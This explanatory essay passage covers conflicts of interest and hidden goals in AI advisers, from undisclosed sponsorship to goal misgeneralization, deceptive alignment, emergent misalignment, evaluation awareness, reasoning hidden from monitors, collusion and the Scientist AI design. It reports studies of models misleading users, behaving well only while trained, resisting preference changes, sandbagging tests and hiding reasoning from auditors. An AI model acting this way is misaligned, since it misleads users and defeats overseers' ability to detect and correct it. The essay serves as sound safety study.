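A result like Gemini's would be surprising if every company had deliberately trained its models to favour the company. A model could also favour its maker by accident, for instance because its training data included a lot of the company's documentation. Such a bias would benefit the owner without reflecting a goal. An owner who discovers the bias and keeps it because it is profitable is harder to excuse than one who is unaware of it, even though the system is the same.

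### Disclosure, instructions and legal duties

Disclosure is the mildest remedy, but current models do it unreliably. The models that Wu and colleagues tested failed to disclose the sponsorship in an average of 65% of the conversations in which they raised a sponsor's flight. An owner can instead have the website attach a label, as OpenAI does with its ads. This works well for a separate advertisement, but a preference that training has spread across all of a model's answers is harder to label. Disclosure by human advisers has also sometimes left clients worse off.

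An honest owner could instead instruct the model to put users first. When Maier and colleagues did this with GPT-4o, its rate of sponsored recommendations fell from 45% to 26%. When Wu and colleagues tried it with GPT-5.1, the rate rose, often to more than 90%. An owner therefore has to test what an instruction does.

Users can partly protect themselves. Maier and colleagues added a short request to the user's message, asking the model to list all the flights in a neutral table and then pick the cheapest acceptable one. The rate of sponsored recommendations from the ten open-weight models fell from 46.9% to 1.0%. Part of this drop was almost guaranteed, because the request told the models to choose the cheapest flight. A request to disregard any instruction to favour sponsors, without saying how to choose a flight, reduced the rate to 3.7%. But users have to suspect a sponsor before they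 think of asking, and Maier and colleagues doubt that comparison shopping would help someone in urgent need of money.

A stronger remedy is a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to put the client's interests first. Investment advisers in the United States already owe one to their clients. For an AI adviser, the duty would have to fall on the owner, since software cannot pay damages. It could forbid an owner to accept payment, by any route, for recommending drug A. However, the owner of a general chatbot might argue that it never agreed to be anyone's adviser. A duty on the human expert who uses the system would not be enough either, since the doctors who received Practice Fusion's alerts already had obligations to their patients.

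The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) tried to regulate the technology more directly. Its *Conflicts of Interest Associated with the Use of Predictive Data Analytics* (2023) proposed requirements for brokers and investment advisers that use predictive tools, including AI, in their dealings with investors. The law firm Vedder Price's *SEC Withdraws Numerous Proposed Rules* (2025) explains that the rules were meant to stop firms from using these tools to influence investors' behaviour in ways that benefit the firm and harm the investor. The proposal could have covered a simple ranking rule as well as a language model, because it did not depend on whether the tool had a goal.

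The proposal's breadth also drew opposition. According to *SEC Withdraws Several Proposed Regulations*, its definition of the technology included any "algorithm, model, correlation matrix, or similar method or process" of a certain kind. 401(k) Specialist's *SEC Pulls Back 14 Proposed Rules from Prior Administration* reports that the Insured Retirement Institute, an industry group, objected to "broad and prescriptive compliance burdens". The SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025 along with 13 others and said any future regulation in these areas would start with a new proposal. The withdrawal left advisers' existing duties in force.

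### Whether an owner's interest is easier to catch than a human's

There is a good argument that clients are better off with an owner's interest than with a human expert's private motive. A dentist who recommends an unnecessary filling may never write down the reason, or even admit it privately. A company usually has to write its interest into contracts, code and instructions before a system can act on it. Prosecutors could describe who paid for Practice Fusion's opioid alert and what the payment was for. When American Airlines asked regulators to reduce the weight that other systems gave to total travel time, its internal documents showed that this criterion tended to lower its own flights in the rankings. An owner's interest is also easier to regulate, because a law can forbid a ranking criterion but can't stop a dentist from wanting more income.

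But the records help only people who can obtain them, and clients see just the answer and perhaps a label. A patient who suspects a dentist can visit another, but many travel agencies relied on a single reservation system, so their customers saw the same bias whichever agent they spoke to. Practice Fusion's alerts ran for years and reached more doctors than any individual salesperson could. Regulators amended the airline rules in 1992 and 1997 because owners kept finding criteria that favored them and that the existing rules allowed.

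An owner's interest is generally easier to forbid when it enters the system through a payment, an instruction or an explicit ranking rule, provided that someone outside the company can inspect the records. It is harder to find when it enters through training data or rewards, because the evidence may be spread over millions of examples that each look harmless. Practice Fusion's settlement required an independent organization to approve any sponsored alert before doctors saw it. A similar check on AI advisers could catch sponsorships that owners declare, but inspectors would also need to test the advice itself to find biases acquired in training.

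## How training can give a narrow system goals nobody asked for

An owner who wants only good advice can still end up with an AI system that pursues another goal, because different learned goals can earn the same scores in training.

### A game agent that ran past the coin

The best-known demonstration uses CoinRun, a video game in which an agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Only the coin earns points. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level, dodging obstacles as skilfully as before.

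The reward was correct, but on the training levels, reaching the coin and reaching the right-hand end always happened together, so both aims earned the same reward. Heading right seems to have been easier to learn.

An agent that ignores the coin can also run into it anyway, which makes its score misleading. In tests described in *CoinRun* (2023), a baseline agent got the coin 55.5% of the time. An agent trained on 100,000 levels did only 3.6 percentage points better, and that difference could come entirely from avoiding monsters and lava.

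To separate a wrong goal from plain incompetence, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of the path *τ* that a system takes:

*p*(agent) = Σ P(*τ* | *R*) × P(*R*) and *p*(device) = Σ P(*τ* | *d*) × P(*d*).

The test compares two explanations for the path a system takes. The first adds up, over possible rewards *R*, the chance that an agent pursuing *R* would take that path. The second does the same for fixed devices *d* that pursue nothing. If the system earns little of the intended reward but the first explanation fits better, it is competently pursuing the wrong thing. A path through a CoinRun level can be 1,000 steps long, which provides plenty of evidence for the comparison. A single recommendation of drug A fits both explanations about equally well, so a tester would need many recommendations under varied conditions.

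A system can also come to value something that was only a means to an end. In another of their games, an agent earned points for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Keys were scarce in training. When the researchers made them plentiful, the agent routinely collected every key before opening the remaining chests, although the spare keys were useless. Similarly, if asking patients for more details usually led to better-scored diagnoses, a medical advice system might learn to seek details for their own sake and keep asking when it already knew enough.

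More varied training helps. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the CoinRun agents. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that an agent trained with coins scattered over the last 20% of each level could then find them anywhere. This worked because the researchers knew which two aims to separate. An owner who suspects that an adviser has learned to please doctors instead of being right can add cases where the correct answer annoys the doctor, but the owner cannot design such cases for an aim that nobody has thought of.

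### When a trained system contains its own optimiser

The CoinRun agent may have had only a strong habit of moving right. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) asked when training would produce something closer to a planner. They define an optimiser as a system that searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective represented inside the system. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle but does no such search, so it is not an optimiser, though the person who designed it was. This definition depends on how a system works internally, whereas the test of varying an answer's effects uses only the system's outputs.

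They give several conditions that make an internal optimiser more likely. The table applies them to a small adviser trained from scratch on one kind of question and to a general language model used as an adviser.

| Condition | Why it favours an internal optimiser | Small purpose-built adviser | General language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varied tasks | Fixed rules cannot cover every case, so searching for an answer pays | Questions resemble one another | Almost any question may arrive |
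| Pressure to be compact | A search procedure takes less room than a long list of rules | Weak if a few rules are enough | Strong, because one model has to cover so much |
| Predicting people | People plan, so predicting them may require machinery for planning | Slight for reading scans, greater for predicting whether patients take their pills | Strong, because people wrote most of the training text |
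| Size | A larger system can represent more procedures, so training is likelier to reach one that searches | Low | High |
| Memory | Storing intermediate results leaves more time to search | None if it answers in one step | Written reasoning can serve as memory |
| No penalty on running time | A time penalty favours ready-made rules over searching | Depends on how fast the owner wants answers | Often met, since many owners pay for long reasoning |

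Hubinger and colleagues illustrate the condition about varied tasks with a simple formula. Suppose a training process has a fixed amount *P* of optimising to spend on *N* kinds of task that each need a different approach. It can spend *f*(*x*) on building a system that does an amount *x* of its own searching, and divide the rest among the tasks. Each task then benefits from

(*P* − *f*(*x*))/*N* + *x*.

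Suppose *P* is 1,000 and each unit of internal search takes 20 units of *P* to build. With 10 kinds of task, building no search gives each task 100 units, while putting all of *P* into search gives each task 50. With 100 kinds of task, the figures are 10 and 50, so search is better. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model, but it explains why they suggest training many narrow services instead of one general system, much as Drexler proposed.

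Judged by these conditions, a small purpose-built adviser is unlikely to contain an optimiser, but a general model meets most of the conditions. The argument is theoretical and does not estimate how often optimisers appear, and Hubinger and colleagues thought that the systems of 2019 contained no dangerous ones. An internal optimiser is not bad in itself, since an adviser that searches for the most accurate answer would be one, but the danger is that its search may use the wrong objective.

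"Risks from Learned Optimization" gives the example of a robot trained to reach doors in mazes where every door happens to be red. The robot might learn to look for doors or for red things, and only a maze with blue doors would show which. One reason the paper gives for expecting such substitute goals, which it calls proxies, is that they save the system work. A child who cared only about having descendants would have to work out that stubbing a toe slightly lowers the chance of reproducing twenty years later, whereas a child who dislikes pain just avoids it. Likewise, sounding like a careful doctor is easier than working out what will happen to the patient.

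This complicates Drexler's proposal to discourage unwanted planning by penalising systems for computing time. Hubinger and colleagues agree that a time penalty makes an internal optimiser less likely. But if one develops anyway, the penalty makes it more likely to pursue an easily computed proxy instead of the intended goal.

### An adviser that behaves well only during training

Hubinger and colleagues worry most about a system with the wrong objective that works out that training will change that objective if it scores badly, and so behaves well until training is over. They call this deceptive alignment and illustrate it with an agent that runs through a small grid five times. Training rewards the agent for reaching corner A, but its own objective is to reach corner B as often as possible. Only the first two runs can lead to changes. If the agent goes to B on the first run, training changes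 its objective and it reaches B only once, but if it goes to A on the first two runs and B on the rest, it reaches B three times.

For this to happen, the system needs an objective that extends beyond the next change to its parameters. It also has to know roughly what training is selecting it for and expect that selection to end. A general language model could easily meet the last two requirements, because its training text describes how developers train and release AI systems. A lasting objective is harder for an adviser to acquire, because scoring each answer separately gives it no reason to care about later ones. Hubinger and colleagues think such an objective is most likely where training rewards planning across episodes. An owner who scored an adviser on a year of conversations with each patient would come closer to giving it one.

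### Narrow bad advice and broad misbehaviour

Training on one subject can also change a model's behaviour on unrelated subjects, even when the model shows no sign of long-term planning. Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code made it give malicious answers to questions unrelated to coding. They called this emergent misalignment.

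In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues reproduced the result at OpenAI and extended it to advice. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects: health, law, education, careers, personal finance, car maintenance, mathematics and science. They had GPT-4o write a correct answer, an obviously wrong answer and a subtly wrong answer to each question, then fine-tuned separate copies of the model on each set.

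They tested the copies on 44 prompts, including a question about what the model would do as ruler of the world. An answer counted as misaligned if it showed malicious intent to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts. Expressing a desire for more power did not count by itself. After training on wrong advice about car maintenance, GPT-4o suggested a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting when asked how to make money quickly.

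| What the researchers trained on or rewarded | Behaviour on unrelated questions |
|---|---|
| Correct advice | No broad misalignment |
| Obviously wrong advice | Broad misalignment |
| Subtly wrong advice | Broad misalignment, at a slightly higher rate |
| Wrong advice, given to a model without safety training | Broad misalignment, at a similar rate |
| A reward for wrong answers, with no examples to copy | Broad misalignment, more in models without safety training |
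| A mixture of right and wrong advice | Depends on the share of wrong advice |
| Text written by people | Broad misalignment only if the trained model was slightly incoherent or the original slightly misaligned |
| Cheating on real coding tasks | No broad misalignment, but more deception and sabotage of oversight |

The correct-advice models are an important control because they show that not all narrow fine-tuning has this effect. The result for subtly wrong advice matters most to an honest owner. Such an owner would not knowingly train a medical adviser to tell patients never to see a doctor, but could miss technical errors in plausible answers if they checked carelessly. The result for human-written text is more reassuring, since it suggests that ordinary flawed data seldom has this effect on a coherent model.

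Turner and colleagues (2025) built three narrow data sets: bad medical advice, risky financial advice and encouragement to take risks in extreme sports. *Activation Oracles* (2025) reports that training on these also leads models to misbehave on unrelated questions, for instance by recommending self-harm or expressing a wish to take over the world.

That paper then tested two smaller models, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B-IT, training each one separately on each set, with ordinary conversation making up half of the training data. Only one of the six models, Qwen trained on financial advice, became significantly misaligned, at a rate of 18%, give or take 8 points. The other five showed almost no effect. Adding harmless examples therefore seems to have helped much more here than in the experiments by Williams and colleagues, perhaps because those models were still rewarded for the harmful behaviour,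 while these were only imitating examples.

A little more training can also reverse the effect. Wang and colleagues took the model trained on insecure code and trained it on 200 harmless examples, and the misalignment disappeared.

### A goal or an adopted character

A model that proposes bank robbery after being trained on bad car maintenance advice might have acquired a goal of doing harm. Or it might have learned to write as the kind of character who gives bad advice and would also recommend crime.

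Wang and colleagues found good evidence of a character inside the model. They compared GPT-4o before and after the harmful training using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features. From 2.1 million features, they picked the 1,000 whose activity had risen most, then increased or reduced each one to see how the answers changed. Ten features strongly controlled misalignment. Increasing the most effective one, which they called the "toxic persona" feature, made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and reducing it suppressed misalignment in the retrained models.

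OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini often mentions its role as ChatGPT while working out an answer. After training that rewarded wrong advice, it sometimes wrote instead that it was playing another role, such as a "bad boy" or "AntiGPT". A reward is a single number for each answer, which is too little information to specify a villain in detail. Wang and colleagues conclude that the training probably drew on a character the model had already learned from the text it was first trained on.

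*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) examines why the damage from narrow training on bad advice is broad but uneven, so that a model may answer some questions maliciously and others normally. The model's internal activity on a question before the training partly predicted how it would answer that question afterwards. The effects of the bad advice therefore depend on what was already in the model.

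The quick reversal also suggests a character more than a deeply rooted goal, though a goal might be just as easy to remove. None of these experiments varied the consequences of an answer. A tester could give the badly trained medical adviser the same case twice, once for a patient who will follow the advice and once for a pharmacist who will check and discard it. An adviser with the goal of hurting patients would have no reason to give the pharmacist bad advice, whereas one that only writes as a bad doctor would give bad advice both times.

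For a patient the difference may be small, because a system that consistently writes as a malicious adviser can do much of the harm that a real one would. But the difference affects which systems are at risk. A small program trained from scratch on heart scans has no text about villains in its training data, so wrong labels would only make it bad at reading scans.

### What a specialised adviser inherits from a general model

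A specialised adviser built from a general model may keep preferences that the general model had. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) looked for such preferences in 23 language models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property, and asked the models to choose between two at a time.

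They then tried to fit all of a model's choices with a single scale. Each outcome *x* has an average value *μ* on the scale and a variance *σ*², which allows for inconsistent answers. The chance that the model prefers *x* to *y* is

Φ[(*μ*ₓ − *μ*ᵧ)/√(*σ*ₓ² + *σ*ᵧ²)],

where Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal curve. If *x* averages one point more than *y* and each has a variance of 0.5, the model should choose *x* about 84% of the time. A model that answered at random would fit no such scale.

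Larger models' choices fitted a single scale of preferences better and contradicted each other less. In the largest models, preferences were circular in fewer than 1% of sampled triples, with the model preferring *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x*. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option highest on their own scale more than 60% of the time.

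Some of these preferences would matter in an adviser. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade roughly 10 American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. Larger models also placed less value on futures in which someone had changed the models' preferences. An adviser with that preference might argue against its own replacement, although Mazeika and colleagues say their results do not show current models actively resisting changes to their preferences. Large models mostly disliked outcomes that would give an AI power through force.

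Larger models also had more similar preferences, even across companies. Mazeika and colleagues suspect this is because developers train on much the same text. If so, an owner who switches to another company's model may get an adviser with similar leanings.

One of the two main replies is that a model's choices depend on how the question is worded. Mazeika and colleagues asked each question with the options in both orders and combined the answers. This cancels a general habit of picking the first option, but it can hide instability. Suppose a model picks *x* 95% of the time when it comes first and 45% of the time when it comes second. The combined figure of 70% looks like a clear preference, even though the model slightly favours *y* when *x* comes second. Larger models were more consistent across such variations, but the study of pre-filled choices described earlier found a strong effect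 of wording.

The other reply is that choosing an outcome in a questionnaire is different from working towards it. Zhou and Ackerman found that models wrote no better for a sponsor whose cause they had ranked highly. In Mazeika and colleagues' own results, even the largest models picked their supposed favourite on just over 60% of open questions. There is good evidence that a specialised adviser can inherit leanings from a general model, but much weaker evidence that it will change its answers to satisfy them.

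### How well auditors can find a hidden goal

If auditors find no hidden goal in an ordinary adviser, they cannot tell whether it has none or they missed it. In 2025 Marks and colleagues deliberately trained a hidden objective into a model and had auditors search for it, so the auditors' findings could be checked against a known answer. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes a similar test from January 2026, in which the company's usual pre-release checks could catch models trained to sabotage it openly, though open sabotage is easier to detect than a slight preference for whichever drug brings patients back.

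Deliberately training a goal into a model does not always work. *Activation Oracles* tested whether one language model could explain what was going on inside another, using six models trained on bad advice as test cases. Five of the six barely misbehaved outside the subject of that advice, so even a perfect auditor could have earned only about two of the five points.

Auditors can examine a model's answers, its written reasoning or its internal activity. The first two are becoming less informative. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how hard a mathematics problem models could solve without writing out any steps. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, whereas the limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their written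 reasoning when told to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. If a model could work out which advice would bring a patient back without writing out its reasoning, auditors would have no written record of that reasoning to examine.

Reading a model's internal activity avoids this problem. Wang and colleagues could tell their misaligned models from the others by the activity of certain features on a single prompt, and the toxic persona feature sometimes revealed the misalignment before the model's answers did. But they knew what kind of misbehaviour to look for, and nobody has identified a feature for wanting patients to return.

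Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that the Anthropic team that studies models' internal workings has moved away from seeking a complete understanding of them. It now concentrates on work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, including monitors that read models' internal activity. One reason is that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. The team does not yet consider its tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

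Models also increasingly suspect that they are being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. According to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic thinks this awareness weakens the evidence from behavioural tests. The company adds that a model might deliberately do badly on a test to improve its chances of release or to reduce monitoring.

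A model that suspects it is being tested can look worse than it is. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen of whether six OpenAI models respected warnings. The models did so 10 to 37 percentage points less often in the test than in comparable real use. In their reasoning, they mentioned that they might be in a test in 57–84% of test cases, compared with 5–24% of real ones. They succeeded in 61% of attempts when they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but in only 23% when they took it for a test of resisting malicious instructions.

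A serious problem for the test that varies an answer's effects is that the system may recognise it as a test. A medical adviser told that a patient will never return might guess why it was given that unusual detail, and recommend drug B only because of that guess. The tester would then see a change that looks like steering towards return visits. An adviser that really did steer towards return visits might recognise the test and give the same answer with and without that detail.

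A text-only adviser should be somewhat less likely than an agent to notice that it is being tested. OpenAI says that models often recognise a test from inconsistencies in the simulated responses of their tools, and an adviser without tools gets no such responses. An auditor could also compare the adviser's real conversations with patients who could return to those with patients who were only passing through. But the two groups may differ in other ways, a problem researchers also faced when they compared busy dentists with idle ones.

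## Designs meant to keep an adviser free of goals, and changes that undo them

Auditors may never be sure that a finished adviser has no hidden goal, so some researchers want to build an adviser that has no opportunity to acquire one. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) proposed a detailed design of this kind, the Scientist AI, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, has since founded the nonprofit LawZero to develop it.

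A Scientist AI would have one part that generates theories to explain a body of data and another that uses those theories to answer questions. It would keep many theories at once, each weighted by its probability given the data. Suppose a theory with a weight of 0.8 predicts that drug A works for 60% of patients, and another with a weight of 0.2 predicts 30%. The system would answer 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 30% = 54%.

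*The Scientist AI*, a non-technical overview by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, divides agency into affordances (ways of affecting the world), goal-directedness and intelligence. The design limits the first two and lets intelligence grow. It cannot remove all affordances, because people act on what an adviser tells them. The safeguards that Bengio and colleagues propose are therefore meant to stop the system from having goals for what happens in the world.

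### Five safeguards

A Scientist AI would be trained to explain a fixed set of data, and nothing that happened after it gave an answer would affect its training. In Williams and colleagues' experiments, chatbots trained on users' ratings learned to mislead gullible people. A Scientist AI could not learn to mislead people this way, because its training algorithm would not receive users' reactions. But this safeguard depends on the owner keeping such feedback out of every stage, including the choice between trained versions. Bengio and colleagues also warn that a fixed objective may not be enough if people ask the system for plans of action.

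The objective should also allow only one correct probability for each question. If several answers scored equally well, a hidden goal could decide between them at no cost. The probability of *A* given *B* is

P(*A* | *B*) = P(*A* and *B*) / P(*B*),

which has a single value unless *B* is impossible. If someone asks how likely a patient is to recover given that the patient is both 30 and 70 years old, the formula gives zero divided by zero, and any answer fits. The safeguard therefore assumes that questions are consistent. Bengio and colleagues admit that very unlikely premises also cause trouble. If *B* has a probability of one in a million, an error of one in ten million in P(*A* and *B*) moves the answer by 10 percentage points. They suggest rejecting questions whose premise is impossible or too improbable.

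Self-fulfilling forecasts give a predictor another choice. If a forecast affects whether a bank run happens, for example, forecasts of 10% and 99% may both prove accurate. People could remove this choice by asking how likely a run would be if nobody saw the answer. The counterfactual oracle works on the same principle, and both methods have the drawback of ignoring how readers will react. Unlike the counterfactual oracle, this method doesn't require people to actually hide any answers.

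This safeguard assumes that the supposition fits the data. If the data show that many banks rely on the system, a world in which its answers have no effect may be nearly impossible, and the problem of arbitrary answers returns. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty and suggest that a second copy of the system could check whether publishing an answer would do harm.

A Scientist AI would also start afresh with every question, so it could not carry a plan from one conversation to the next. Bengio and colleagues caution that a hidden agent could still work out its situation from details in a question. They recommend questions that leave out any reference to the system or ask about a world in which it has no influence. A goal can also survive without memory if training has stored it in the system's parameters. A medical adviser that had learned to favour return visits would favour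 them in every new conversation.

The remaining safeguard is meant to counter theories that explain the data well but also contain instructions to pursue a goal. The system would initially give simpler theories a higher probability, halving it for every extra binary digit (bit) needed to write the theory down. Ten bits of hidden instructions would therefore divide a theory's initial probability by 2¹⁰, or 1,024. Bengio and colleagues also expect the instructions to worsen the theory's predictions, partly because pursuing a complicated plan would use up scarce computing power.

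This assumes that the extra bits explain nothing. A theory that is ten bits longer makes up the penalty if it correctly predicts ten yes-or-no observations that the shorter theory can only guess, because each one doubles its relative probability. A theory that describes people's goals will often make up for its length, since people wrote so much of the data. But describing a goal is different from having one, and Bengio and colleagues think a hidden agenda would be hard to sustain, though they say the threat needs more research.

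### What LawZero has proved

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), Bengio, Richardson and colleagues turned these ideas into a mathematical argument about the predictor, the part of the system that assigns probabilities. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) announced the argument as a formal safety case.

In this version of the design, a separate step before training rewrites most texts as records of who said what. A brochure's statement that drug A is the best treatment becomes "the manufacturer wrote that drug A is the best treatment". The predictor separately estimates whether drug A really is the best, using whatever best explains all the records. This is meant to prevent it from repeating the brochure's claim and from adopting goals that people express in writing. In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio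 expects that such a system may withhold knowledge but will not lie.

Training must also never select a predictor because of what would happen if people used it. Bengio and colleagues illustrate this with a number that moves up or down by one at each step. If the forecast probability of an upward step is between 25% and 75%, it becomes the actual probability. A predictor could therefore steer the number towards 10 by forecasting 75% whenever it was below 10 and 25% whenever it was above, and every forecast would be accurate.

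A symmetry condition rules this out. Let *f*(*z*) be the forecast of an upward step when the number is at *z*. A predictor that has no preference between up and down must satisfy

*f*(*z*) = 1 − *f*(−*z*).

Steering towards 10 requires a forecast of 75% at both 5 and −5, which add up to more than 100%, so it fails the condition. Steering towards zero passes, because it requires 25% at 5 and 75% at −5, which add up to exactly 100%. Bengio and colleagues point out this gap. They also do not expect a trained predictor to meet the condition exactly, and require only that training treat mirror-image predictors alike.

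Their theorem limits the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor. A program around the predictor would withhold any answer that the predictor itself expected to raise the chance of a specified harm too much. To be dangerous, a predictor would therefore have to underestimate that harm repeatedly. Let *R* be the largest share of dangerous predictors, before training, among predictors with about the same overall error. Let *C* be the largest factor by which training multiplies that share. Then

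P(dangerous) ≤ *C* × *R*.

If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a million.

The result is reassuring only if *C* and *R* are small. Bengio and colleagues give reasons to expect this but say that neither can be calculated directly in practice. To illustrate *R*, they imagine a mental-health chatbot that does serious harm only if the predictor makes 100 wrong safety judgements about each of 100 users. If 1% of predictors made each of these errors, and the errors were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000.

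But a single learned habit can cause thousands of errors. If 1% of predictors underrated the danger of flattering unhappy users, the share of dangerous predictors could be close to 1% regardless of the number of users. Bengio and colleagues stress that their figure is illustrative and that the theorem does not assume independence. They also concede that dangerous predictors could be much more common if the errors that cause harm barely affect the predictor's overall score. The theorem does not cover honest mistakes or deliberate misuse.

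The system has not been fully built. Bengio and colleagues specify what the rewriting step must achieve but give no finished algorithm for it. LawZero's research list includes an experiment on ordinary language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers disturbed a model's internal activity at one sentence, either by switching parts of it off at random, as developers have done during training, or by adding random noise. The models could easily identify the sentence, often with perfect accuracy, and could learn from examples to tell the two disturbances apart.

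A model might therefore be able to recognise from the inside that it is being trained, though the researchers raise this "training awareness" only as a possibility. Such awareness would help the kind of system Hubinger and colleagues feared, one that behaves well only until training ends.

### Asking for a plan

The safeguards suit a system that estimates probabilities, but clients often want to know what to do. Suppose a hospital asks for a plan that gets its patients to take their pills, and the system answers by predicting what a successful plan would look like. Among the plans in its data, 99% rely on honest reminders and 1% on frightening patients with invented test results. The honest plans succeed 5% of the time and the deceptive ones 95%. The share of successful plans that are deceptive is

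0.01 × 0.95 / (0.01 × 0.95 + 0.99 × 0.05) = 16%.

Asking for success has made a deceptive plan 16 times as likely, although the system has only made an accurate prediction. If the plan had to succeed independently at two hospitals, the share of deceptive plans would rise to 78%. Bengio and colleagues warn that producing likely plans could mimic the pursuit of a reward, and this is one way it could happen. They also worry that when a goal is hard to achieve within the safety rules, the system will produce plans that exploit gaps in those rules. As a remedy, they propose that a copy of the system estimate the harm from each plan and reject the risky ones.

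*Tools want to become agents* adds that the best plan may involve the system itself. The hospital's resources include a very capable AI, so a system searching for the most effective way to use them might recommend that it be allowed to message patients itself. It could recommend this without wanting influence, but a hospital that followed the recommendation would have turned its adviser into an agent.

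### Memory, feedback and tools

Bengio and colleagues explain that one could turn a Scientist AI into an agent by feeding its answers and any new observations back into the next question. With that information, a medical adviser could learn which wording brought a particular patient back and use it again. An adviser without memory might still tend to encourage return visits, but it could not adapt its approach to each patient over several conversations.

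Feedback can also enter through training. Bengio and colleagues would allow later observations to be included as ordinary records in a larger data set for a new training run. A new version could then learn that patients who heard from the adviser in March tended to return in April, without being rewarded for making patients return. But if the owner chose between versions by counting returning patients, the choice would favour whichever version brought more back. Whether the records are harmful can therefore depend on how the owner uses them, and an outsider might find that use hard to check.

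Tools let a system act beyond writing text, such as by searching a database or running a program. Bengio and colleagues would permit a tool if it improves the answer to the current question and its results serve only as information. Looking up a drug trial meets both conditions. Accuracy alone would be a poor test, because a system could also make its forecast of reported side effects more accurate by phoning patients and discouraging them from reporting any. The proposal therefore forbids training the predictor to use its tools to influence events.

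For tasks that need action, LawZero's design puts the decisions in a separate program with written criteria that people can inspect. In an example from *AI Safety* (2026), such a program might propose installing a software patch, and the predictor would forecast the likely consequences. In an interview with Wiblin, Bengio agreed that the design is more compatible with agency than people had appreciated, and said he could have presented it better.

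The combined system may have goals, but the owner has to write them down where an auditor can read them, which is better than having them hidden in a model's parameters. Writing goals down doesn't protect clients from an owner who chooses a bad one. Bengio and colleagues leave the safety of such combined systems to future work.

### Whether owners will leave an adviser as it is

An owner may add memory and tools to an adviser that lacks them if doing so makes more money. Drexler still expected people to keep making the most important decisions themselves. Tactical situations, such as a fast-moving attack, might require faster responses than any person could manage. But he thought people could still make strategic choices at their own pace, with AI advice on excellent options, and that competition gave them little reason to hand those choices over. He added that laws and institutional rules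 typically require human oversight in medicine.

The writer Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that people have an incentive to turn advisory AIs into agents, partly because human approval slows the work. If approval takes a share *h* of the total time, even an infinitely fast AI can speed up the whole process by a factor of only 1/*h*. When approval takes half the time, the limit is a factor of two. In chess contests where people teamed up with computers, the human players at first chose most of the moves themselves. By around 2007, teams increasingly lost because of human mistakes, including clicking on the wrong square.

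Gwern also argues that agents will give better answers than tools. A system that can choose what to read, how long to think and which experiment to run learns more from the same effort. For example, a clinical trial that stops as soon as the evidence is clear may need only a fraction of the usual number of patients. Gwern adds a short proof that the best agent does at least as well as the best tool, because an agent can always choose just to answer.

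The proof assumes that the agent has learned when acting helps. It also ignores actions that raise the agent's score but that the client would have refused. Many of Gwern's examples of agency, such as concentrating on the relevant part of an image, take place inside the system and involve no aim beyond the answer. His comment on Google Maps, Karnofsky's example of a harmless tool, is more relevant to advisers. Drivers follow the app's directions and so change the traffic, sometimes for the worse.

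Products in 2026 mostly fit Gwern's forecast. Yu (2026), in *Deep Research of Deep Research*, describes how the uses of language models broadened from answering questions to acting as assistants and then as general-purpose agents. Deep research products combine the roles of adviser and agent, since they use an agent to help a client investigate a problem. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, mention an AI project that moved a 500,000-line program to another programming language in under two weeks. They expect tasks that still need people to become bottlenecks, which would increase the pressure to automate those too.

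These products do not refute Drexler, because an agent can rewrite a program that people chose. But people can formally be in charge of a decision without really making it. Gwern points out that people who rely on a machine's choices gradually lose the skill to check them, as drivers do when they follow GPS. If a hospital board approves every plan its adviser recommends, any bias in the recommendations becomes hospital policy.

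### Several advisers checking one another

A client who cannot rule out a hidden goal in one adviser could consult several. Drexler thinks a group of advisers can give trustworthy answers even if none of them is trustworthy alone. One objection is that very intelligent systems might infer that others like them exist, and then all give the same false answer to pursue a shared goal.

Drexler replies that systems considering lying together would infer just as easily that the group contains systems unlike themselves, with different knowledge and abilities, and that some of these would act as competitors or hostile judges. They would then recognise that lying together was risky or impossible. On this argument, collusion is a greater danger among similar systems that share a goal and face no opponents. Drexler also agrees with Paul Christiano that the case for robust collusion relies on many unstated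 assumptions.

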